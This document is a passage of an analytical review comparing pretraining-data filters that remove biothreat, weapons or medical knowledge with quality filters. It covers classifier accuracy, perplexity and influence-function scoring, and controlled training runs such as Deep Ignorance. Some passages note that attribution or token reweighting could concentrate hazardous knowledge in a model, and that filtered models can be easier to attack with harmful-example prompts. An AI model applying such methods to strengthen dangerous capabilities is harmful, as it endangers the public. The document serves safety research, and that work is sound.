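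| Underlying model | F1 (validation) | F1 (test) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| 65-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu to fill in masked words | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two 61-million-parameter models, one reading left to right and one right to left | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same pair, trained half on medical papers | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The pair enlarged to 113 million parameters | 0.844 | 0.885 |
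| The pair enlarged to 224 million parameters | 0.856 | 0.894 |

A classifier needs the text on both sides of a word, because only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security. Models such as ModernBERT use both sides when they learn to predict masked words, but Rathi and Radford say this training can produce internal representations that suit probes poorly. They therefore trained two next-token predictors, one in each direction, and gave the probe the output of both. They attribute the success of their small models to the training text, arguing that a model trained on educational and medical pages represents medical distinctions clearly, while a general model spreads its capacity over all subjects.

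Their table supports the ranking better than it supports the explanation. The largest gain came from switching to a pair of models that read in opposite directions. Adding medical papers raised the validation score by 0.004 but lowered the test score by 0.003. Moving from ModernBERT to a model trained on FineWeb-Edu helped, but it changed the architecture as well as the text, and the test pages also came from FineWeb-Edu. The final classifier may not be small either. If 224 million is the size of each half, as 61 million was for the smaller pair, the final pair has about 448 million parameters, more than ModernBERT-large. The smaller pair, with 122 million parameters in total, is the clearest evidence that a small specialist can beat a large generalist.

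For whole documents, Rathi and Radford trained a probe on the same pair with labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and it reached an F1 of 0.941 on the test set. This can't be compared with the 0.94 of Anthropic's small model because the subjects and test documents differ.

Two of Rathi and Radford's findings would interest a team that selects useful text. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, so the team could do without the autoencoder. A larger token classifier trained on the imperfect labels of a much weaker one became more accurate than the weaker one, but this did not happen when both classified whole documents. Neither finding seems specific to medicine, though Rathi and Radford tested no other subject.

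### The two pipelines side by side

The table compares the hazard filters with FineWeb-Edu, the quality filter whose construction is best known. The last column gives the evidence, with dates, that hazard researchers took each part of their filters from research on useful text.

| Stage | FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Hazard filters (2025–26) | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from a strong model | Llama-3-70B scores 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 | Llama 3.3 70B labels about 75,000 web pages; Claude Sonnet 4 labels 128,000 documents; experts' labels for papers near biothreats | Anthropic's team cites 2024 work on grading text with a model |
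| Cheap imitator | Linear regression on an embedding model | Fine-tuned ModernBERT; small fine-tuned language model; linear probe on a pair of models | None for the general idea; fastText dates from 2016 and serves both fields |
| Threshold | Keep pages scoring 3 or more | Remove above 0.0105 (biothreats) or 0.939 (weapons); F1 peak (medicine) | None; both fields compare several cut-offs |
| Full scan | 15 trillion tokens, 6,000 H100-hours | 410 million documents, 2,880 H100-hours (biothreats) | The text scanned is itself the output of a 2024 quality filter |
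| Test runs | Matched models of 1.71 billion parameters | Matched models of up to 6.9 billion parameters | Design common to both; final training stage modelled on OLMo 2, an open model |

Researchers building hazard filters most clearly borrow data from work on quality filters. O'Brien and colleagues trained on DCLM, so their filter removed hazardous pages from a corpus that a quality filter had already reduced. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu, which is also quality-filtered, because models trained on ordinary FineWeb did too badly on medical tests for any damage from filtering to show. Chen and colleagues also took their canary method from research on choosing useful examples.

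However, an earlier date does not prove borrowing. Training a small model to imitate a large one is a general technique that either field could have picked up elsewhere. Classifiers that remove unwanted text, and the word lists that came before them, are also older than FineWeb-Edu. Rathi and Radford cite work on filtering toxic language that goes back to 2019.

There is a little evidence that hazard research also influences how useful text is selected. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue for a new way of choosing useful text, and they list Rathi and Radford's token classifiers among the low-compute alternatives it should outperform. They are using hazard research as a benchmark for data selection, though they do so when discussing how to remove toxic language.

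Quality and hazard pipelines differ most in how their makers define success. A quality team can judge a filter by a single average, while a hazard team has to decide how much harmless ability to give up for a given reduction in harmful ability. Some hazard labels also require specialists, or a model without refusals, which few people outside a large laboratory can obtain. But the biggest practical difference comes from how rarely hazardous text occurs.

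### Why rare targets change the arithmetic

Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. A classifier flags 95 per cent of the hazardous documents and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It catches 950 hazardous documents and misses 50, but the developer also loses 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless documents. Fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged documents are hazardous, and the F1 score is 0.04.

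Now suppose the developer tests the same classifier on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents. It flags 950 of the hazardous documents and 50 of the harmless ones, so its precision and F1 are both 0.95. This is one reason an F1 of 0.96 on documents written for testing gives little idea of how a filter will perform on a real corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues' figures show the effect on real web text. Their word list had a precision of at least 44 per cent on test sets in which about a third of the documents were threat-related. Llama 3.3 70B labelled only about 8,500 of 75,000 web pages flagged by the list, or 11 per cent, as threat-related. Similarly, the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 removed only about a ninth of what the list had flagged. The two estimates are not independent, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

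The same arithmetic shows why it helps to run a word list before the classifier. If about 1 document in 100 is threat-related, a classifier with 95 per cent recall and 5 per cent false positives has a precision of about 16 per cent. Among the documents that the word list flags, about 1 in 9 is threat-related, and the same error rates would give a precision of about 70 per cent. The real gain is smaller, because the harmless documents that the list flags are the ones most similar to threat-related text.

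A quality filter has an easier task. If 9 per cent of pages are worth keeping, as FineWeb-Edu's filter suggests, the same error rates give a precision of 65 per cent. The mistakes also matter less. If the filter throws away a good page on the French Revolution, the corpus has many others, and keeping a dull page wastes only a few hundred tokens of training. Such errors are scattered across the corpus and barely change an average score.

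A hazard filter makes most of its mistakes on subjects close to the hazardous one. If all 49,950 lost documents in the example came from 100,000 pages on biology and medicine, the model would lose about half its training text in those fields. The 50 missed documents may matter more. Rathi and Radford warn that an efficient learner could pick up a capability from a few mislabelled examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering errors, cost and damage to the data as reasons why large corpora are hard to filter.

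If a filter must either remove some harmless text or keep some hazardous text, its developer will usually prefer to remove the harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues did so with little drop in general scores, but their tests would not have detected every loss in specialised biology, and the developer of a model for medical research might choose differently.

### Scoring text by how models respond to it

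A classifier judges text by its resemblance to labelled examples. Another approach uses a language model's own predictions. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low loss means that the text holds few surprises for it. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, used loss to find text that would help a model in a particular field. They trained one small model on text from that field and another on a random sample of a large general collection, then scored each sentence *s* of the collection by

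*H*ᵢ(*s*) − *H*ₙ(*s*)

where *H*ᵢ is the loss per word under the model of the field and *H*ₙ the loss per word under the general model. They kept every sentence that scored below a threshold *T*.

The subtraction matters because some sentences are easy for any model. A stock phrase such as "thank you very much" has a low loss under both models, which shows nothing about its subject. Moore and Lewis justified the method with Bayes' rule. The probability that a sentence from the collection belongs to the field is

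*P*(field | *s*) = *P*(*s* | field) × *P*(field) / *P*(*s*)

The two models estimate *P*(*s* | field) and *P*(*s*). The share of the collection that belongs to the field, *P*(field), is unknown, but it is the same for every sentence and so does not affect the ranking. Dividing by sentence length was essential. Without it, the score had a correlation of −0.92 with length, and selecting by it was not significantly better than picking sentences at random.

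Moore and Lewis used the proceedings of the European Parliament as the field and a general collection of 3.4 billion tokens. A model trained on the whole collection had a perplexity of 135 on new parliamentary text. Perplexity is loss on an exponential scale, so lower is better. Selecting by the field model's loss alone lowered perplexity to 124 with 36 per cent of the collection, and selecting by the loss difference lowered it to 101 with less than 7 per cent. They wrote that they cared only about the resulting language model, not about classification accuracy. Fifteen years later, Anthropic's best-scoring classifier gave disappointing results in training.

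The canary score works in the same way. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on harmful documents, and in another version simply put such documents in a model's prompt. They labelled a document harmful if this canary model had a significantly lower perplexity on it than the base model. Because perplexity is an exponential of loss, comparing the ratio of two perplexities with a cut-off is the same as comparing the difference between two losses. In the notation of Moore and Lewis, the two rules are:

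Keep *s* if *H*(field model) − *H*(general model) < *T*

Remove *s* if *H*(canary model) − *H*(base model) < *T*

Suppose a page on nerve agents has a loss of 2.1 per token under the canary and 2.9 under the base model, and a recipe has losses of 2.6 and 2.5. Subtracting the base model's loss from the canary's gives scores of −0.8 and +0.1, so a threshold of −0.5 flags only the page on nerve agents. If the developer trained the canary on geometry instead, the same program would flag pages on geometry, and the developer would keep those pages rather than remove them.

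Chen and colleagues credit the method to Mindermann and colleagues (2022). According to Matlin and colleagues, that work selects, during training, examples that a model can learn but has not yet learnt. A page worth choosing early in training may therefore not be worth choosing later. A page's canary score does not change in this way, because both models used to compute it are fixed before the scan begins. At Anthropic, the canary score performed worse than the fine-tuned classifier, and the team did not pursue it.

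### Influence functions and the reversed sign

Developers want to know how much a page changes what the model can do, and neither resemblance nor surprise measures that. Rathi and Radford make this point about their own classifier, which finds text related to medicine. Some of that text adds little to what a model can do, while text that never mentions medicine may still help it answer medical questions. Data attribution tries to measure a page's effect directly. The obvious way is to retrain the model without the page and see what changes, but that takes a training run for every page.

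Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training text *z* on a test question *q* as

*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the loss and ∇*L* its gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. *H* is now a matrix, the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula multiplies the two gradients after correcting for that curvature. If training on *z* and *q* would move the parameters in similar directions, the influence is positive and *z* has helped the model with *q*. With *n* training texts, removing *z* raises the loss on *q* by roughly *I*(*z*, *q*)/*n*.

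Suppose a toy model has two parameters and we ignore the curvature. A test question has the gradient (3, 1), page A has (2, 0) and page B has (−1, 1). The influence of A is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, and that of B is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, so page A has helped the model with this question and page B has hurt it. A developer would keep A and look for more pages like it if the question is about algebra, but would remove A if the question is about culturing a virus.

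Both purposes use the same steps until the last. Developers rank texts by their total influence on the test questions, then keep the top of the list if they want to raise the test score or delete the top if they want to lower it. Some papers write the formula with a minus sign, following Koh and Liang (2017), who measured the effect of giving a text more weight instead of less. A team that misses this difference could remove the text it meant to keep.

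A hazard team can combine the two aims in one score:

*D*(*z*) = *I*(*z*, forget questions) − λ × *I*(*z*, retain questions)

The method removes the texts with the highest *D*, and λ (lambda) sets the weight given to harmless ability. The second influence in this formula, taken alone with a positive sign, is a quality score.

The symmetry holds exactly only for very small changes. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a text, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture are separate questions, and that an estimate for one does not answer the others. If 500 pages teach the same fact, each has a tiny influence because removing any one of them does almost nothing, but removing all 500 could erase the fact. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which large models seldom reach.

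### What attribution had achieved by 2026

The accuracy of attribution depends on how much computing a team can use. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a free software library that implements several methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times on different selections of text and checked how well each method had predicted the effects. The predictions from MAGIC, which works backwards through the entire training process, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. SOURCE, which approximates that process in a few segments, scored 0.39. Two methods that need only the finished model, EK-FAC and TrackStar, scored 0.26 and 0.18. TrackStar, the least accurate of the four, is the easiest to apply to a pretraining set because it scales best to very large corpora.

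Attribution has had mixed success in choosing useful text. Matlin and colleagues, who report no experiments of their own, find both gains and losses among the policies tested during pretraining. In experiments with models of 125 million to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing text by its similarity to a reference collection did not outperform random selection or an attribution-based method. *Influcoder* (2026) takes the same approach as FineWeb-Edu, training a small encoder to imitate influence rankings that require heavy computation. It notes that influence methods need a separate gradient for every candidate text, which limits their use on large collections.

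Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced the toxicity of a 160-million-parameter model back to its training text. Dropping the most influential 10 per cent of documents cut toxicity by a tenth at most. Dropping half the documents cut it by a third, but worsened the model's perplexity by 21 per cent. Coalson's team then scored individual tokens by their influence on toxicity minus their influence on non-toxic text (much as *D* does), and suppressed about 2 per cent of tokens during pretraining. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models of up to 1 billion parameters, and fluency stayed within the normal range. Tokens chosen with the small model also worked for larger ones, but only on the same corpus.

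Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from threat-related papers. They then used the attribution method MAGIC to find the tokens that had most improved the model's answers to the harder WMDP biology questions. Retraining without the top 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when the team removed the same share at random. Because the experiment used fine-tuning on text already rich in threat-related material, it does not show that the method could find rare hazardous passages in trillions of tokens. The team's ethics statement also reports that reweighting the tokens identified as hazardous improves the model's score on the benchmark, so the same method can be used to strengthen hazardous knowledge as well as to filter it out.

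Results are uneven for behaviour, as opposed to knowledge. Quirke and colleagues cite work in which filtering by attribution reduced the bad conduct that models pick up from narrow harmful training. It did so about as well as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes better. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), another study of such conduct, also treats WildGuard as a strong baseline. It removes the most influential fine-tuning examples and retrains 12 times for each filter to average out chance. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that attribution does not do so reliably. Subliminal learning is an especially hard case because traits pass between models through data that shows no visible sign of them.

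For tracing facts to training text, simple keyword search still competes with gradient-based attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a standard keyword method did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution with paired runs like those of a hazard team. They trained one model with the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact and one without them, and compared the two to confirm where the ability came from. They then checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. A hazard filter based on influence scores might therefore remove helpful background and leave some dangerous statements in place.

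Like Chen and colleagues, Rathi and Radford propose filtering by influence as future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that tracing risky capabilities to particular training examples could help developers curate safer data. It also describes curation experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow. Matlin and colleagues want to compare attribution with perplexity scores and classifiers at the same total cost, including the cost of discovering what to look for. They warn that a map from training text to capabilities could also help someone concentrate harmful skills in a model. A capability team could use the same map to find text that teaches mathematics.

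## What controlled training runs with and without hazardous text show

Controlled training runs directly measure what a piece of text contributes to a model, which attribution only estimates. Three teams have published such runs for hazardous text or a harmless stand-in, and others had already done so for toxic text such as insults and hate speech. Most of the teams wanted to know whether removing the text damages a model's general ability. Their results also provide some evidence about which text builds that ability, though less than one might expect from the amount of computing used.

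### Deep Ignorance: five versions of the data

O'Brien and colleagues compared five models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on differently filtered text. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture that was half new web text, 30 per cent academic and encyclopaedic text, and 20 per cent instructions and questions with answers. The team raised the learning rate again at the start of this final stage. Filtering removes tokens, so the filtered models repeated a small part of their data to reach the same total. The pretraining runs cost 476,000 dollars in total.

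The strict filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from the word list, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage and 9.4 per cent in the final stage. The mild filter sent those documents to the ModernBERT classifier, which cleared many of them, so this filter removed only about 5 per cent of documents in the final stage. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Main stage | Final stage | Biothreat, options shown | Biothreat, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
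|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

Both biothreat columns use the stricter subsets of WMDP, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. With the options shown, the test has 868 questions, because the team dropped those that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. With the options hidden, the model sees only the question, and the team takes the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

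The filtered models scored at about chance when the answer options were hidden, but kept between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over chance when they could see the options. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

General ability seems to have improved in three of the four filtered models. The one with the best average scored 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of that gain came from a seven-point lead on LAMBADA. A separate experiment in the same paper, apparently on the same two models, gives the unfiltered model 51.9 on LAMBADA instead of 47.1, which shrinks the gap to about two points. In that experiment, the team fine-tuned both models on 98,764 multiple-choice questions to check that the filtered model did poorly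 on biothreat questions because it lacked biology knowledge, not practice with the format. Biothreat scores rose by only two points in each model, which supports that explanation. But LAMBADA scores rose by eight to ten points, and a test whose scores change that much for reasons unrelated to filtering is poor evidence that filtering improves general ability.

Models trained with the strict filter in the final stage scored 43.2 on MMLU whichever filter the team had used in the main stage, while those trained with the mild filter in the final stage scored 43.9 or 44.8. The choice of filter in the final stage may therefore have mattered more for general knowledge than the choice in the main stage, which was ten times as long. However, these are single runs, and the differences are smaller than the noise that Magnusson and colleagues found between identical models of 1 billion parameters. In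 at least one version of the mild filter, the team also replaced the documents it removed with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text steady, so the filter changed more than the amount of hazardous text. Capability teams make the same kind of choice when they decide how much scientific text to include in the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues had already made another such choice to get a useful baseline. An experiment on removing knowledge of biology needs an unfiltered model that has some, so they put more science into the final mixture than OLMo 2's had, to raise the WMDP score. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent on the full biology test, while OLMo 2 at a similar size scored 67.3 per cent after training on far more text. A capability team would learn little from the recipe itself, but the researchers got some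 practice in raising a benchmark score by choosing text.

The paper's most transferable result may come from an experiment that failed. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biothreat papers to contain false biology, then added them to the final stage of training, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further. Biothreat scores often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit cues in the questions. Multiple-choice scores could also mislead others who use them to judge the effect of synthetic training text, because scores can rise even when the text is false.

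### Anthropic's pairs of models

Chen and colleagues trained their pairs at what they call a medium size, without giving the number of parameters. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, a drop of 2.9 points. They report it as a reduction of 33 per cent because they count only the margin over guessing:

relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

Filtering cut the margin over random guessing by one third for Anthropic's model. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25 per cent or as large as 41. By the same formula, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the margin over guessing on the full biology test by 46 per cent, as accuracy fell from 52.8 to 39.9 per cent. The two reductions are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's questions were not limited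 to biology and its unfiltered model scored much lower to begin with.

For prose and code, the team measured perplexity and used a different formula:

relative score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.2, the score would be 0.98. In both formulas, a score of 1 means no change and a lower score means lost ability.

The team then varied the threshold and plotted the hazard score against the score for each harmless capability. Filtering did little harm to prose, code, MMLU and natural science (the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU). At a threshold of 0.939, which gave the 33 per cent reduction, none of the harmless scores dropped significantly. When the filter became too aggressive, natural science scores fell most, as expected, since these subjects are closest to chemical and biological weapons. Mathematics scores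 were noisy, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. The most likely explanation is chance, since a filter for weapons text has no obvious way of improving arithmetic. The SmolLM2 team's method of testing mathematical text on a partly trained model avoids this problem.

Chen and colleagues also compared filters by training models on the text each filter kept. Adding the list of dangerous names to the small fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve the balance between safety and usefulness. The two-step filter that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their best-scoring classifier, did worse than the small classifier alone.

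Classifier scores can help predict how well a filter will work. Rathi and Radford filtered their corpus with each of the six token classifiers they had built, setting each to flag 20 per cent of tokens, and trained a series of models on each result. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters. They tested their classifiers on pages from the corpus they were filtering, whereas Anthropic used invented documents. A team selecting useful text should likewise test its classifier on real pages, as the FineWeb-Edu team did.

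### Removing tokens or whole documents

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents gave the largest gain in efficiency at a fixed model size. Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu with between 3 and 50 per cent of tokens removed, either individually or as whole documents. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filtering always raised loss on biology papers less than document filtering did.

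Their counts of medical tokens explain why. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents are of average length, the filter removes 9 medical tokens and 9 others from every hundred. It also misses much medical text, because 77 per cent of documents contain at least one medical token and many of those contain only a few.

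A token filter can work in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal replaces the words with a placeholder, which keeps out more knowledge but breaks up sentences.

The team also tested its 1.8-billion-parameter models on an Indian medical entrance exam and an American medical licensing exam, and the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Filtering did not change scores on non-medical science or the humanities, but token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. On open-ended health questions, token filtering cut the share of correct answers at least tenfold, and document filtering cut it by less. The gap between the two methods widens with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown on medical text was about 7,000-fold for token removal and 30-fold for document filtering.

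Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective in models of up to 521 million parameters. The researchers suggest that a developer could use this result by releasing a filtered model to the public and, at fairly low cost, training the missing subject back into a copy for trusted users. A capability team would be more interested in the implication that text on a subject has a lasting effect even if it appears only in the first part of a run. The evidence covers one subject and fairly small models.

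Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds, with three random seeds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and ordinary questions no more often. This was the most surprising result, because one might expect a model that has never read about medicine to be bad at recognising medical questions, and so hard to train to refuse them. Masking did about as well as no filter. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

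The researchers' explanation is that refusal only requires the model to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. In support, they found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered several hazardous subjects might therefore be unable to set different rules for each.

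The team also made two incidental findings unrelated to medicine. It had to teach its models the multiple-choice format before their exam scores were informative, and adding questions from three sources (everyday physics, yes-or-no reading questions and short narratives) gave substantial gains, especially on tests of reasoning. Training on 122,000 examples in all raised accuracy on new questions of the same kinds from 23 to 66 per cent. Separately, training on a full set of 1.1 million chat examples gave less coherent answers than training on a subset of 460,000. Both findings would interest people who train small assistants, though teams that do so regularly probably know them already.

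The token filter itself may be more useful, because a developer could mask navigation menus, repeated slogans or garbled passages inside otherwise good pages instead of keeping or dropping the whole page. Finer selection matters most when good text is scarce, and Rathi and Radford give the same reason for wanting precision. They did not test whether masking poor-quality tokens improves a model's general ability.

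### Toxic text, from 2023 to 2026

Research on toxic text is older and compares the two kinds of filter more directly, because researchers have tested both in the same experiments. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that quality filters and toxicity filters, tested in separate training runs, affected models' abilities differently. Removing toxic text made models less likely to write it but worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. Some developers want models that can recognise toxic text, for example to moderate a forum.

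The two kinds of filter also remove very different amounts of text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the sentences removed among those that mention people listed in Wikidata. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 per cent, and two word lists removed between 0.4 and 4.2 per cent, depending on the gender and origin of the people mentioned. Two quality filters removed between 11 and 45 per cent. A filter that removes one sentence in two hundred can hardly change general scores much. Counts of this kind also reveal losses that a general score would miss. The larger word list, for instance, removed 4.2 per cent of sentences about Western women and 2.3 per cent of those about Western men.

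*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) is one of two studies that year that raised doubts about removing toxic text. The researchers varied the share of training text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, between 0 and 20 per cent. Models trained on more of it wrote more toxic text when given no further treatment. The researchers then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity as it writes, to make the output less toxic. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan rose to 10 per cent, then increased beyond that, though it stayed below that of the model trained on clean text. They suggest that 10 per cent is the best share for models and data sets as small as theirs. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to check that steering had not reduced toxicity merely by damaging the model.

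Maini and colleagues combined filtering with rewriting, in which a language model turns harmful pages into safer ones. With one of their prompts, the model rewrites a page as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child, in which the parent keeps the original ideas but explains why some of them are sensitive. They also found that filtering toxic and harmful text sometimes made models easier to attack with adversarial prompts. Their explanation, like that of the 4chan study, was that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

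These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, so O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one filtered and one not. The two had similar general scores, but the filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for propensities such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no special facts. The refusal results of Rathi and Radford fit this account. They add that a model trained without toxic text is still trained on most of the words that toxic text uses, so toxicity is harder to pick out than an unfamiliar subject.

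The distinction is plausible, but the direct test used only one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending it to large ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that models trained only on safe text can still arrive at unsafe behaviour by reasoning and generalising. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the training text.

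Quality filters have a milder form of the same problem. They tend to remove text that looks bad, but the toxicity experiments show that such text can teach a useful skill. This may be why models trained on FineWeb-Edu are weak on Reddit and Twitter text.

### What an unchanged score teaches

The finding that hazard researchers report most often is that general scores did not change. For a developer who wants a safe model, this is good news, but it is almost useless to a developer who wants a better one. A rough calculation shows why. With FineWeb-Edu, going from 38 billion to 350 billion tokens, or 9.2 times as much text, raised MMLU accuracy by about 3.4 points. Suppose that scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of useful text, and that the 8.4 per cent of documents removed by the strict filter had taught the model nothing at all. Replacing them with ordinary text would increase the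 useful text by a factor of 1.092 and raise MMLU by

3.4 × ln(1.092) / ln(9.2) ≈ 0.13 points

Replacing the removed documents would raise the MMLU score slightly if they were worthless, and lower it by about the same amount if they were twice as useful as the rest. Neither change would be detectable, because with margins of error like Anthropic's, and assuming those are standard errors, two models' scores must differ by more than about one point to be distinguishable from chance. A capability team therefore can't use the experiment to learn which was true.

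Scores on a narrow subject can fall sharply when a filter removes a small share of the text, because most of what a model knows about the subject may come from a few documents. Removing less than a tenth of the text brought scores on biothreat questions down to chance. Tests on neighbouring subjects can therefore make a hazard experiment informative about capability. Suppose that a developer lowers the filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, the filter removes another 1 per cent of the corpus, and the chemistry score falls by three points. That 1 per cent is evidently rich in chemistry, and a developer who wanted a model to be better at chemistry could increase its share instead of removing it. A threshold curve contains many such comparisons, and a capability team would otherwise need a training run for each.

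How much outsiders learn depends on what the developer publishes. Chen and colleagues plotted curves for five kinds of harmless ability, but they gave only one threshold as a number and did not report the size of the models or the share of text removed. Outside readers can see that natural science ability falls first, while Anthropic's staff also know how far it fell and which documents caused the drop.

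Equal-size controls apply to any data experiment, and they matter more as filters remove more text. By the calculation above, a model that lost 8 per cent of its text without replacement would drop only about 0.13 points on MMLU, while one that lost half would drop by more than a point from lack of text alone. Without the control, a developer could mistake the effect of a smaller corpus for the effect of a worse one. However, the control was standard in published work on quality filters by 2024, so an experienced laboratory would learn nothing new from its use in a hazard project.

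A capability team would have little use for the drop in WMDP scores, the resistance to hostile fine-tuning or the best share of 4chan text, because these concern behaviour that a safety team wants to suppress. The refusal result might be an exception. If a model can learn to decline questions about subjects missing from its training data, developers might use the same method to stop it from inventing answers. Rathi and Radford tested refusal only on medical questions, and only in models whose training data they had deliberately filtered to remove medical text.

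## What happens to both kinds of filter as models grow

Nearly all the training runs described so far used models of at most 7 billion parameters, but developers build far larger ones. Research published in 2026 suggests that quality filters help less as compute grows and may eventually do harm, while hazard filters hold a model back more and more on the subject they remove.

### Raw web text against five filters

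Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked how good a model each body of text could produce if computing cost nothing. For a data set *D*, they looked for

*L*\*(*D*) = the lowest loss over all model sizes *M* and training lengths *N*

They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer, until the loss stopped falling much or they ran out of compute. DCLM's pool of 240 trillion tokens was too large for them to train on in full, so they ran five filters over a random sample of about 670 million tokens. Because the sample was random, each filtered set was the same fraction of the raw text as it would have been at full size.

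| Filter | What it requires | Share kept (per cent) | Tokens left (millions, approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | At least two common English words | 50.4 | 338 |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3 | 304 |
| English | A high score from a language classifier | 28.2 | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13 | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1 | 14 |

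They measured loss on three collections of cleaned or synthetic text, one of them FineWeb-Edu. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on raw text did worse than those trained on any of the first four filtered sets, and it seemed unlikely to catch up. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on raw text overtook those trained on all five filtered sets after enough training, and larger models did so sooner. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text reached the lowest loss overall.

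Mohri and colleagues then degraded the raw text by adding documents of invented words or extra web pages with their words in random order. This made small models perform worse, but the gap closed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models given shuffled pages outperformed the model trained on the raw sample alone after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception was the model given eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which was still behind when training stopped at 100 billion tokens. Models can still learn from shuffled text, because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France keeps "France" and "Paris" near each other.

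To see whether the result held for more text, they enlarged the sample to 10 billion tokens and compared raw text only with RefinedWeb. A model of 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before raw text did better than RefinedWeb, three passes through a sample of 2 billion, and ten passes through the sample of 10 billion. A 15-fold increase in text therefore required about 150 times as much training. For a model of 80 million parameters, raw text never did better on the largest sample. With more raw text, models therefore need to be larger before filtering stops helping.

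### How far away the crossing point is

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these measurements to the full 240 trillion tokens. They counted the compute for a run as

*C* = 6 × *M* × *N*

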